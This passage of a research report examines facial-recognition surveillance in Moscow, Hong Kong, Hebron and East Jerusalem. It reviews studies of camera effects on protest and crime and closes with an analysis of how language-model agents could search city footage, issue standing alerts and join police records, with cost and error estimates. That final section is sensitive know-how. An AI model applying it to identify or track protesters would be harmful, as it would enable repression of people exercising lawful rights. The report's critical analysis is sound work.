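In July 2023 the judges found unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. They accepted that the police had some legal basis, although the law on covert investigations they relied on covers only crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative. The judges strongly doubted the quality of the rules. Russian law allowed the police to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which could mean any court case. It set no limits on the situations, purposes or people involved, and the government pointed to no authorisation procedure, supervision or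 remedy.

The Court decided the case on whether the measures were necessary in a democratic society. It required a high level of justification for face recognition, and the highest for live use. Glukhin had protested peacefully without blocking or damaging anything, so the judges found no pressing social need to identify him with face recognition, let alone to track him down with live cameras. They awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

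The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest, because the Court expressly declined to decide whether police face recognition is justified in general. Cocito's (2024) commentary on the case, *Glukhin v. Russia*, concludes that the judges considered the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. A government with detailed rules and a serious crime to investigate could still win a similar case.

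The judgment has had almost no effect in Russia, which left the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022. Russia is still bound by rulings on earlier events but refuses to comply, according to OVD-Info. By the end of 2022, the group had helped detainees file 18 lawsuits against Sfera in Russian courts, and trial courts had rejected every claim that it knew had been decided. Moscow's transport department refused to disclose the legal status of people on Sfera's lists, arguing that the lawsuit could reveal how its security technology works. People wrongly listed therefore have no practical way to find out why. The judgment matters more in countries that remain in the Convention, where national courts must take its reasoning into account.

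### Hong Kong's SmartView

Hong Kong's police began installing SmartView, a network of street cameras, in 2024. They switched on face recognition across it on 16 November 2026, according to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l'IA scrute les visages dans l'espace public* (2026). The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports that the first phase put more than 10,000 cameras in busy places with high crime. The police plan to add 20,000 a year, reaching about 60,000 by 2028. That would be about eight cameras per 1,000 residents, roughly half Moscow's current density.

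At a briefing before the launch, a senior officer emphasised finding suspects and missing people, especially elderly people with dementia. The software will also monitor crowds and read number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). Two days after the launch, the police gave a Chinese state-run newspaper a fuller list of purposes, which included protecting national security and maintaining public order as well as fighting crime (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*).

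The police also described their safeguards:

- They will keep footage for no more than 31 days and face recognition data for no more than 180 days.
- Only a small number of trained officers may use face recognition, and they need a supervisor's approval each time.
- The system logs every operation for later review.
- Officers must assess anything that the software flags and use other methods of investigation before they act.

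Hong Kong's rules are stricter than Moscow's. The Russian decree on metro security required stations in the highest category to store data for at least 30 days, while Hong Kong sets a maximum. But Hong Kong keeps face data about five months longer than video. A person who learned of a false match in the third month could find that the police had already deleted the footage needed to disprove it, unless they had saved it as evidence.

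The approval rule is also unclear. A supervisor could approve each search of old footage with one photograph, but not every comparison against a live watch list. At the briefing, the officer spoke of "thousands of eyes" working 24 hours a day, which suggests a live system. If a supervisor approves only the addition of a name to the list, that single approval could cover months of tracking across the city.

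Critics worry most about the national security purpose. Hong Kong's security laws cover speech as well as violence, and in 2024 a court jailed a man for 14 months for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan. Human review would not protect such a person, because the officer would correctly confirm the face match. Suspicion of the cameras predates SmartView. During the 2019 protests, demonstrators cut down "smart" lampposts because they feared the posts could recognise faces.

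The police also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls, which would bring private spaces into the network. They say this complies with the city's privacy law. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), an article from the volunteer-run site anoni.net, found no public response from the privacy commissioner as of 8 November, a week before the launch. It is too early to say how the police use face recognition, because the network has had it for less than three weeks and there is no documented political case.

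### Checkpoints in Hebron and cameras in East Jerusalem

Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) is the fullest account of Israel's systems. It draws on interviews with Palestinian residents, Amnesty's own survey of cameras, and testimony from Israeli soldiers collected by Breaking the Silence, an organisation of former soldiers. The report describes Red Wolf, a facial recognition system at military checkpoints in the part of Hebron that Israel controls. A camera scans the face of each Palestinian who arrives, and the system compares it with a database that contains only Palestinians. If the system has no record of the person, soldiers can refuse passage, and the software adds the face to the database.

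A watch list in London or Moscow causes trouble for the people on it, but Red Wolf also causes trouble for Hebron residents it has no record of. Soldiers also carry a phone app, Blue Wolf, which retrieves a person's file from a photograph. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that army units had competed for prizes for taking the most pictures.

In East Jerusalem, the police run a camera network in the Old City called Mabat 2000, which Amnesty says has had face recognition since an upgrade in 2017. Amnesty's researchers surveyed the Old City and nearby areas, including Sheikh Jarrah, and found one or two cameras every five metres. Some came from Hikvision and others from the Dutch company TKH Security.

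The Israeli military neither confirmed nor denied the account. It replied that it carries out necessary security operations while trying to limit the harm to Palestinians' daily routine, and that it could not discuss its capabilities. The soldiers operated the equipment, so their testimony is good evidence of how the checkpoints work, but it cannot show how often the software is wrong. Israel rejects the charge of apartheid in the report's title, but the description of the checkpoints does not depend on that legal conclusion.

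Israel later extended the technology to Gaza. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that the army was using software from the Israeli company Corsight there, and that officers said it had wrongly identified some civilians as wanted Hamas militants. A newer Corsight product did well in the British laboratory tests described earlier. Grainy footage and partly hidden faces probably explain much of the difference. The consequences of an error also depend on who operates the system. A false alert in Britain normally leads to a conversation with a police officer, while in Gaza it could lead to detention and interrogation by the army.

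### The three systems compared

| | Moscow | Hong Kong | East Jerusalem and Hebron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Broad police, transport and data laws | Existing privacy law, plus the force's own rules | Israeli law in East Jerusalem; military rule in Hebron |
| Watch list | Wanted suspects and people fined for protesting; reportedly men contesting conscription | Unpublished; police mention suspects and missing people | At Hebron's checkpoints, a database of Palestinians only |
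| Documented use | Hundreds of detentions, some confirmed by police testimony | No known political case so far | Control of daily movement, according to residents and soldiers |
| Means of challenge | Russian courts, so far without success; Strasbourg only for events before 16 September 2022 | Privacy commissioner and local courts, both untested on this system | Israeli courts, but the army does not disclose its capabilities |

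Moscow is the strongest evidence against Chinese supply being the main cause of repressive surveillance. Political detentions involving its Russian and Belarusian software, which runs partly on American chips, are better documented than those linked to any of the exported systems in the previous section. The Israeli systems are weaker evidence because some of the cameras are Chinese, but the army's own database and rules determine who gets through a checkpoint. A supplier can still matter, as Huawei's technicians probably did in Uganda, but mainly by helping a government do what it already wanted to do.

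Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including Sfera, the Xinjiang police platform, American plate readers and British face recognition vans. They expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to vary significantly between types of government, but found such features, including pooled government data and weak human oversight, in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They chose systems with plenty of public documentation in English, so their study shows that these features can occur in a democracy but not how often they do.

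A country's democracy rating is too crude a measure. Israel, for example, holds competitive elections, but the Palestinians who pass through Hebron's checkpoints cannot vote in them. The institutions that matter are those that people on the list can use themselves, such as a court that will hear their case or a regulator that can make the police disclose an entry. In Moscow and Hebron they have little access to either, and in Hong Kong nobody has yet tried to use them.

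## Measured effects on protest and crime

Court files from Moscow can link an alert to a detention, but they cannot show how many protests never happened because people feared the cameras or because police had already detained the organisers. Measuring that requires comparing many cities over several years. Nearly all the statistical work on protest comes from China. The evidence on crime is broader and includes Ecuador's system, one of the exports described above.

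Police tend to buy surveillance equipment where they expect protests or crime. The best-equipped cities may therefore have the most of both, and a simple comparison between cities would make the equipment look like the cause.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather to deal with this problem. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a news-based event dataset they also used in their study of surveillance exports. They searched almost three million government contracts for police purchases from 7,837 companies that make face recognition. They compared prefectures, each roughly a city with its surrounding counties, quarter by quarter.

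When a prefecture had one standard deviation more unrest, its police signed 0.20 standard deviations more contracts in the next quarter (standard error 0.04). Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and the effect faded within a few quarters, which suggests that police were reacting to events. But something else could have driven both the unrest and the purchases. Factory closures, for example, might lead workers to protest and officials to give the police more money.

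Weather is useful here because police budgets cannot affect it. The team started with 18 measures, including rain, thunder and visibility, and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but it became informative once combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day, since a thunderstorm can only stop a protest that would otherwise have happened. When the researchers used only the unrest that this method predicted, the estimate nearly doubled to 0.38. However, the procedure divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different divisions was 0.24. The published 0.38 is therefore on the high side, and the true effect is probably closer to the simple comparison.

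The researchers then asked whether the same weather led to fewer protests in places that already had more face recognition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a spell of protest-friendly weather brings ten extra protests to a city with little of the software and seven to a similar city with a lot of it. The estimated effect of the software is the three missing protests. The model is

unrest = β₁·AI + β₂·weather + β₃·(weather × AI) + controls,

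where "AI" is the amount of face recognition that police had bought by the previous quarter and "weather" is how far conditions favoured unrest. The controls include a fixed level for each prefecture and each quarter. If the software helps police contain unrest, β₃ should be negative. The table shows how far one standard deviation more of each type of purchase weakened the effect of favourable weather.

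| What the authorities had bought | β₃ (standard error) | Cut in the effect of favourable weather |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for the police | −0.227 (0.115) | 25% |
| Police face recognition combined with cameras | −0.569 (0.228) | 62% |
| Face recognition for other public bodies | −0.044 (0.030) | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

Beraja and colleagues describe the second result as a halving, although their coefficients imply a somewhat larger reduction. High-resolution cameras without the software did not reduce unrest.

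The estimate for face recognition alone is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from almost no effect to a cut of about half. The design also has a weakness, because officials controlled the purchases but not the weather. A prefecture that bought a lot of face recognition might also have had better-run police. The last row of the table tests for this kind of problem. If the cause were competent government or a general enthusiasm for technology, purchases by hospitals and schools should show a similar effect, and they do not. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since the standard errors are large enough that the gap between the first and last rows could be due to chance. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the main result.

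Face recognition seems to dampen surges in unrest, but there is little sign that it lowers the usual level. In a quarter with average weather, the model estimates almost no difference in unrest between places with a lot of face recognition and places with little. Places with more of both face recognition and cameras had more unrest in average weather, presumably because troubled places buy the most. They had less only when the weather was at least 0.4 standard deviations more favourable to unrest than average. The researchers do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

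Critics have also objected to the team's definition of a surveillance contract, which includes every contract with a local police department. Many of these are unrelated to surveillance, such as those for office supplies, assistants or building repairs. The team counted only purchases from face recognition companies, which excludes office suppliers. But its list of companies includes Hikvision, so an order for ordinary cameras or a maintenance visit could still count as face recognition.

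Other records of local spending in China support the claim that unrest drives purchases. Localities spend more on digital surveillance when they have many protests, and violent protests raise spending much more than peaceful ones. The protesters' demands make no significant difference, so officials seem to be buying surveillance to guard against disorder in general.

### What the contracts did for the suppliers

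The purchases also benefited the suppliers. Beraja and colleagues followed firms before and after their first police contract from a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years after the contract, these firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Before the contract, their output had not been growing faster than other firms'. The extra products included software for both commercial customers and governments, and the chance that a firm began exporting tripled.

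To check whether any government contract would have had the same effect, the team compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same places. Police contracts led to significantly more new software, probably because of the data that comes with police work. One contract in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang required a system covering at least 30 million people.

The 49% figure is based on a count of new registrations and major upgrades, so it does not measure quality. The political motive is inferred from timing, because no contract states one. Still, the result supports the team's explanation of China's export advantage, which is that police demand at home helps build products sold abroad. A government that imports the finished system does not get this boost to its own industry.

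### Cameras with and without face recognition

A much larger dataset supports the finding that cameras alone achieve little. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, used image recognition to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street photographs from 577,637 places in China. The researchers matched the cameras with the locations of 136,330 protests and with each city's purchases of face recognition.

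Cities with face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. Having more cameras was not, on its own, reliably linked to fewer protests. At street level, cameras deterred protest only in the most heavily watched places and within about 200 metres. Protests may have increased between 200 and 400 metres away, and there was no effect beyond that. Cameras seem to have moved some protests a few streets away without reducing the city's total.

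The paper's explanation is that people can see cameras and avoid them, while face recognition lets the police work out who was in the crowd and visit or detain the organisers before the next protest. Face recognition also needs cameras to supply the faces.

This is the best available evidence that integration matters for political control. More cameras were associated with fewer protests across a city only when police also had software to identify the people in the images. The two Chinese studies use very different protest data but reach the same conclusion about cameras alone.

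Both studies inferred integration from the presence of cameras and face recognition in the same city, but a city can own both without connecting them. Many cities probably did not connect them, since ChinaFile judged coordination between Chinese police systems to be partial at best. The averages may therefore understate what a fully connected platform can do. The newer paper also reports a city-level association, with no equivalent of the weather method. Cities that buy face recognition may also have more informers or harsher police, and either could reduce protest without any software.

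### Arrests before the protest

If police stop protests by detaining organisers, arrests should rise as protests fall. *To Repress or to Co-opt* (Xu, 2020) tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a national police computer system that China's central government began funding in 2001. The project's first phase built population databases, identity tracking and internet surveillance, and its second added street cameras.

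In Xu's theory, people hide their opinions from a dictator who might punish them, so the dictator cannot tell determined opponents from the mildly dissatisfied. The dictator therefore spends on welfare and public services for everyone, to keep the mildly dissatisfied from joining a protest. Once surveillance identifies the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper, so the theory predicts more arrests and less spending on the general public.

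The ministry introduced the system in different counties at different times, so Xu could compare the change in counties that had it with the change in counties that did not yet have it. For example, if arrests rose from two to five in the first group and from two to three in the second, the estimated effect would be two arrests. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups and any nationwide trend. It assumes that without the system both groups would have changed in the same way.

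Xu found that the system increased the number of political prisoners and spending on public security, while spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell. The ministry might have started with the counties where it expected dissent, which would violate the method's assumption, so Xu also matched counties with similar histories and found the same pattern.

The rise in arrests is more informative than the fall in public spending, which fits the theory but could also mean that counties spent more on police and had less left for everything else. Either way, a city may have fewer protests because it has already locked up the people who would have organised them. The study concerns databases at least as much as cameras, so it shows the political value of the records that a platform links to its sensors.

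### Cameras and crime

Crime is easier to study, because many places have installed cameras and most police forces publish figures. In a review for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, Piza (2026), in *Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology*, puts the average reduction in crime from cameras at about 13%, with no significant effect on violent crime. The details matter more than the average:

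- Cameras that staff watched live reduced crime by about 15%, while cameras that only recorded had no significant effect.
- Cameras combined with measures such as police patrols or better street lighting reduced crime by about 34%.
- In two recent studies, police combined cameras only with number plate readers or gunshot detectors, and crime did not fall significantly.

Adding sensors did not help unless someone responded to them, which weakens the sales pitch for integrated platforms. Results on serious violence are more encouraging for American police information centres, which resemble command centres, but only in a handful of cities. Unlike the sensor results, adding software to cameras in China was associated with fewer protests. Surveillance may reduce protest more than crime because identifying one organiser can stop a whole demonstration, whereas identifying one thief prevents only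 that thief's later crimes.

*Keeping an Eye on the Villain* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of cameras on crime in Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019. Because cities may install cameras in response to crime, the study compared cities by how many camera manufacturers they already had. A city with local manufacturers tends to install more cameras for reasons unrelated to its crime rate, so this comparison should isolate the effect of the cameras.

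Cities with denser camera networks saw crime fall significantly faster, especially crimes in public view. Residents there also felt safer, were more satisfied with the government and worked longer hours, women in particular. The researchers estimate the cost at about $5,922 per crime prevented and consider this highly cost-effective.

The method works only if camera manufacturers affect crime only through the cameras. That is doubtful, because electronics companies cluster in prosperous cities such as Hangzhou, where Hikvision is based. Such cities may also have adopted mobile payments sooner, leaving less cash to steal. The pattern for publicly visible crime supports an effect of the cameras, but pickpocketing also happens in public and would fall as people used less cash. The cost estimate also omits any harm that police do with the cameras to people who have committed no crime.

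### Ecuador's cameras

Ecuador provides the best estimate from a country that imported its system. *Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025) studies the cameras of ECU-911, the emergency system that the intelligence agency later used to watch the streets. By August 2019, ECU-911 had 4,730 cameras, only a few of them with face recognition.

The researchers divided the area around each camera into 100-by-100-metre squares and counted the reported property crimes in each square every month. Officials had placed cameras in high-crime areas, but the exact spot within an area depended largely on practical matters, such as whether there was a pole and a good internet connection. Squares near a camera should therefore resemble squares slightly farther away, apart from the camera.

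Property crime fell by about 33% in squares with a camera, compared with squares more than 500 metres away. The effect weakened with distance and reversed beyond 300 metres, roughly the limit of the cameras' view, so some crime had apparently moved just out of view. After subtracting this displaced crime, the researchers estimate a net fall of about 12%, or 5,800 fewer reported crimes a year. Emergency calls followed a similar pattern, so changes in how often victims file police reports are unlikely to fully explain the result.

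If some crime moved more than 500 metres, it raised crime in the comparison squares, and the study overstates the cameras' effect. The crime data also begin in 2014, two years after the first cameras were installed, so the oldest cameras have no earlier period for comparison. Still, 12% is close to the average in Piza's review, and it casts doubt on press reports that Ecuador's system was too thinly staffed to do much about crime. About 1,000 employees do only surveillance work. The study also cites research on cameras in Medellín, Colombia, and Montevideo, Uruguay, which found falls of 19% and 20% and no displacement.

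### Huawei's figure for Kenya

Suppliers claim much larger effects. Huawei said that crime fell by 46% from 2014 to 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its safe city covered, more than three times the average in Piza's review. CSIS compared this claim with figures from Kenya's National Police Service. In Nairobi and Mombasa, where the system had been installed the year before, crime in 2015 fell by less than Huawei claimed and rose slightly, respectively. By 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. The Africa-China Reporting Project gives the 2017 total as 7,434 crimes, citing the national statistics bureau.

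Both sets of figures could be accurate, because Huawei's claim is about the areas its cameras covered and the police figures are for whole cities. Ecuador's results show that crime can fall sharply near cameras and much less overall. But Huawei's before-and-after figure is weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because it has no comparison area and Huawei chose the area and the period. The later rise does not prove that the system failed, either. A better emergency line can encourage more people to report crimes, and Nairobi might have had even more crime without the cameras.

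Huawei's other claims are even harder to check. CSIS found a presentation in which Huawei claimed that violent crime had fallen by 15% and citizen satisfaction had risen from 60.2% to 98.3% in an unnamed "XX Safe City". The presentation gave no source or dates.

*Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Kenya's government announced more cameras in June 2026, linked to command centres, for Nairobi and five other towns. The interior minister cited rising petty crime in the capital, including pickpocketing and youth gangs. Cameras seem best at reducing this type of street crime, yet the minister described a rise in a city that has had a safe city system since 2014. The system may have been too small, its operators may not have followed up on what they saw, or other causes of crime may have outweighed its effect.

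### Eleven African countries

The Institute of Development Studies found no compelling evidence that smart surveillance had reduced terrorism or serious crime in any of the 11 African countries covered by its report, according to a release published by IPS. CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa*, a law firm's summary of the report, adds that court records show few prosecutions based on surveillance footage.

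This could mean that the systems do not work, but a lack of proper testing seems more likely to explain most of it. Wakabi, the report's co-editor, told CIVICUS that the systems are expanding with little public information about how they operate, and a study like Ecuador's needs the location and installation date of every camera. The lack of an effect on serious crime also fits Piza's review, which found none on violent crime. Property crime might have fallen without the researchers being able to detect it. The shortage of prosecutions suggests that the systems may not work, but footage can also lead police to a suspect without reaching a court.

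The burden of proof should nonetheless fall on the governments, which hold the data that would settle the matter.

### What carries over from China to importing countries

The results on crime are the most likely to apply elsewhere, because researchers have found similar effects in Latin America. A city that buys cameras and pays people to watch them and respond can reasonably expect a modest fall in property crime, perhaps 10 to 20%, but not much change in murders. A city that buys the equipment but cannot staff the command centre should expect a smaller effect.

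Even in China, cameras without recognition software did not reduce protest across whole cities. This is the safest protest finding to apply to other countries, and it suggests that such cameras are unlikely to reduce citywide protest in Lusaka or Belgrade. Many of the export deals in CSIS's count may therefore have little effect on the overall level of protest. But CIVICUS's interview with Wakabi describes activists who stay away from protests for fear of being identified later, and nobody has measured how many do. A citywide average also does not show what happens in one central square, where a government may care far more about keeping crowds away than about the total number of protests.

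The effect of face recognition on protest is much less certain to carry over to other countries, since it depends on what the police can do once they identify someone. *The Sentinel State*, a 2024 article in The Diplomat, argues that Chinese equipment improves surveillance in authoritarian states, but that China's system is strong because it combines technology with the party's organisation. Two studies of surveillance workers support that view. *Under Watchful Eyes* (Guo, 2024) found that neighbourhood surveillance workers made complaints less likely to grow into unrest, but additional cameras did not. These workers visit people the authorities consider a threat, try to settle disputes, and lose pay if a complaint turns into collective action.

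Some Chinese cities also track these workers by phone and require live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied these cities using 51,611 procurement contracts. They saw significantly fewer protests, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Part of the effect that other studies attribute to face recognition may therefore come from this workforce, which a buyer of cameras does not receive. An importing government could copy the phone tracking cheaply, but it would first need a similar workforce.

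Moscow's police detained listed activists in the metro without an organisation like China's, using ordinary officers and a good database of faces. Of the importing countries described earlier, those that come closest to Moscow's conditions, such as Uganda, have biometric identity records and police who can detain people with little interference from courts. No study has yet estimated whether protest fell in Uganda after the cameras were installed.

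Xu limits the theory of targeted repression to stable dictatorships that do not depend on natural resources. Algeria falls outside it because its large oil and gas revenues let the government both buy support and repress opponents. Kenya and Ecuador fall outside it because they hold competitive elections, and a government that cut public services while imprisoning more people would risk losing the next one.

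## What language-model agents could add to a camera network

Most camera networks record far more video than their staff can watch. This limits what they achieve, because cameras that only recorded had no significant effect on crime in Piza's review. Large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions, could do some of the watching. Researchers have built most of the components but have tested them on small networks and stored clips, not on a whole city.

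### From a typed request to a report

Suppose a detective types, "Find the white van that stopped outside the pharmacy on Tuesday evening and list where it went." Published systems can already attempt most of the steps this would require.

Software has to index the footage before anyone can search it with words. One method uses a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models*, cut each recording into clips of 10 to 30 seconds and store a caption for each one, such as "a white van parks and the driver enters a shop". A detective then searches the captions. If the model didn't mention the van's broken tail light in the caption, a search for that detail will miss the clip.

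The other method needs no captions. An embedding model converts each image and the detective's description into lists of numbers, which are similar when the image matches the description. Comparing these lists is fast but imprecise. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a spare key. A similarity search returns many moments with a key in them, but only a few show where the person put it down. They therefore add a "decision model", which reads the question and a caption together and outputs a relevance score without writing any text.

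Text-based video search ends with a ranked list of clips, and a person still has to piece the story together. A language-model agent plans the steps itself and calls tools, such as a camera search, until it reaches an answer. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Refer-CityFlow and M3Track*, published a working example for traffic cameras:

1. A language model converts the request into a form with fields for vehicle type, colour, camera, direction and time. If an important field is empty, it asks the user.
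2. The system selects the cameras and the time window, from recordings or live streams.
3. It chooses a detector, software that finds objects in an image. A fast detector handles common vehicles, and others accept free descriptions of unusual ones. A tracker then follows each vehicle from frame to frame.
4. Another program compares vehicles from different cameras and joins the sightings that seem to show the same one.
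5. If the result does not fit the request, the system can change its settings or widen the search and try again.

When a user typed "Find black vehicle go straight", the system asked four questions before it searched.

The language model in this design handles only text, while ordinary tracking software processes the video. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was enough for the main tests. So a city that already owns detection and tracking software could probably add an agent without replacing its cameras.

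Developers can also give an agent more tools. *Thinking with Cameras* (2026) describes a model that moves and zooms a surveillance camera until it has enough detail to answer a question. To finish the detective's request, an agent would also have to look up the van's plate in the vehicle register and write a report. None of these systems connects to police files, but current agents routinely search databases, so finding the right van is the harder part.

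### Four possible gains for the police

Search by description needs no watch list, unlike live face recognition and plate alerts. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), summarises a Financial Times article on the shift to this kind of search. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones accept almost any request, such as vehicles with fresh paint or people who changed clothes several times in a day. A European official whose country uses the technology told the newspaper, "We are able to look for behaviour, not objects". The official is a satisfied customer, and the claim comes with no error rates. If the search works even moderately well, though, police could search after a demonstration for everyone who carried a certain banner, including people they had never heard of, and the length of time footage is kept would matter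 more than the watch list.

An officer could also give a language-model agent a standing instruction in plain words, such as "alert me when more than ten people gather outside the ministry", without needing a programmer or the supplier. In the Xinjiang police app, developers had to build each type of alert into the software with its own form. Repurposing a camera network would become much easier and would leave fewer traces in contracts and software code, where researchers have found most of their evidence so far.

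The third gain is that an agent could join records. New York did this by building one platform around its records. An agent could instead log in to several separate systems, use each one's ordinary search page and carry results from one to the next. A city could get much of the effect of an integrated platform without merging its databases, so a law that only forbids merging them would not prevent it. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented systems can also support authoritarian practices, because they spread responsibility among several bodies. An agent would combine the information while responsibility stayed spread among those bodies. It would still need access to each system and something to connect the records, such as the single identity number that made the Xinjiang platform possible.

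Finally, police would need fewer staff to watch and search footage. How much this saves depends on how many cameras there are and how closely anyone watches them.

### The cost of watching every camera

A city with 100,000 cameras, more than Hong Kong plans and fewer than Moscow has, would produce 2.4 million hours of video a day. If one person could watch ten feeds for an eight-hour shift, which is generous, watching all the video would take 30,000 shifts a day. With five-day weeks, the city would need 42,000 employees before allowing for holidays. At an assumed $20 a shift, wages would be $600,000 a day.

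If a vision-language model read one frame from each of 100,000 cameras every ten seconds, it would read 864 million frames a day. Companies charge for such models by the token, a small piece of text or image. At 300 tokens a frame, the model would read about 259 billion tokens a day, which would cost about $13,000 at $0.05 per million tokens.

The result is sensitive to the assumed price and number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues estimated that the same set of requests would cost from $0.11 to $1.83 across four language models, though all four interpreted at least 97% of the requests correctly. The first estimate also covers only the tokens the model reads. If the model also writes a 60-token caption for each frame, and written tokens cost eight times as much, the total rises to about $34,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

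| Assumption | Frames the model reads each day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| One frame every ten seconds, 300 tokens, $0.05 per million | 864 million | $13,000 |
| The same, plus a 60-token caption per frame at $0.40 per million | 864 million | $34,000 |
| Price ten times higher | 864 million | $130,000 |
| One frame every second | 8.6 billion | $130,000 |
| A filter that passes on 8.63% of frames | 75 million | $1,100, plus the filter |

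Even the highest of these costs is less than a quarter of the assumed wage bill. The comparison overstates the savings, however, because no city employs 42,000 people to watch cameras. At Kampala's ratio of operators to cameras, this city would have about 16,000 operators. Most footage goes unwatched, so an agent would replace relatively few existing jobs and would mainly review video that nobody watches now.

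Sampling one frame every ten seconds can also miss people and brief events on a street. Someone walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres between frames and could cross a camera's view without appearing in any of them, and a bag snatch takes a second or two. A system that has to catch brief events needs at least the one-frame-a-second setting.

Screening video with a small detector first reduces the number of frames a large model has to process. *MemoVAD* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) runs the detector on a computer near the camera and sends a clip to the large model only when the detector's result is uncertain and the system has stored nothing similar. On UCF-Crime, a standard collection of 1,900 surveillance videos, it sent only 8.63% of clips to the large model. Its accuracy score was 89.45, compared with 90.10 for a version that sent every clip. On a second collection, of films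 and games, it sent 15.72%.

Filtering would cost the city about $27,000 a day if each camera needs its own device, and a device costs $500 and lasts five years. The test computer processed 36 frames a second, about enough for one camera at normal video speed. The filter would cost more than it could save if the large model reads only one frame every ten seconds, but at one frame a second it would save about $118,000 a day. It also reduces the video traffic on the network. The share of uncertain clips may be different on real streets, because UCF-Crime contains far more crime than an ordinary camera records.

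A police force could also run a model on its own machines. *VESSI* (2026) tested small open models on surveillance footage, including two Chinese ones with about seven billion parameters, and describes models of this size as practical for security control rooms. A force with its own model pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens, and no outside company can see its searches or cut off its access.

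### False alerts and failed steps

Errors limit an agent more than price does. If the model wrongly raised an alert on one frame in a million, 864 million frames a day would produce 864 false alerts, or one every 100 seconds. Checking them at ten minutes each would take 18 eight-hour shifts a day, which a large city could afford. But most alerts would be wrong, as with face recognition. If the system also caught 40 real events a day, only about 4% of its alerts would be right. Ten standing instructions, each with the same error rate, would produce 8,640 false alerts a day.

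False alerts would not be spread evenly either. A shop mannequin that the model misclassifies as a loiterer appears in 8,640 frames a day. Software can merge such repeats into one alert, so the number that reaches an officer could be well below 864. Bad weather can raise the number by causing false alerts on thousands of cameras at once.

Published tests are also too small to show an error rate of one in a million, since most use only hundreds or thousands of clips. If a system makes no errors in *n* trials, its true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million frames without a mistake. The city in the example produces that many frames in five minutes, so a police force could easily measure the rate on its own network.

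Errors also accumulate in requests with several steps. The van search needs at least five: interpret the request, choose the cameras, find the van, follow it and look up the plate. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure spoils the result, a five-step search succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a ten-step search about 60%. These rates are for an agent that never notices its mistakes. If it caught and repaired half of them, each step would succeed 97.5% of the time and the five-step search about 88%.

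When the agent finds no van, the failure is obvious and the detective has lost a few minutes. It is harder to notice that the agent has followed the wrong van, because the report gives a real owner with a real address and nothing in it looks wrong.

### Tests of search by description

Search by description is the most advanced of these abilities. *Heterogeneous Vision-Language Ensemble with Disagreement-Aware Reranking for Text-Based Person Anomaly Retrieval* (Vu, Tran Thi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system entered in a 2026 competition to match 1,978 written descriptions of people's behaviour to the right image among 36,773. Some differences were small, such as that between walking down stairs and falling down them. The system ranked the right image first for 85.1% of descriptions and in the top five for 97.7%.

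The design saves money in the same way as the camera filter. Several embedding models rank the images, and a vision-language model looks at the leading candidates only when these cheaper models disagree.

In this test, an officer who checked the top five pictures would nearly always find the right one. In police work, the person may never have passed a camera, and the software would still return its five best candidates, all of them wrong, just as a face search without a threshold does. The competition measured how well systems rank images when the right one is among them, so its scores are a poor guide to how often an innocent lookalike would come first.

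### Tests of spotting unusual events

Standing instructions are harder, because the model has to decide whether anything has happened. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite surveillance clips of one to three seconds and asked it to label each one abnormal or normal. With a short general instruction and one-second clips from one dataset, ShanghaiTech, every clip it flagged was abnormal, but it flagged fewer than 2% of the abnormal clips.

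Listing the types of event to look for helped far more than lengthening the instruction. With the best wording and three-second clips, the model caught 53% of the abnormal clips, and 81% of its alerts were right. The best result on the other dataset, CHAD, was clearly worse. An instruction to report "anything unusual" is therefore nearly useless with this model, while one that names fights or falls works moderately well. Police would have to know in advance what to look for, which removes part of the advantage over preset alerts.

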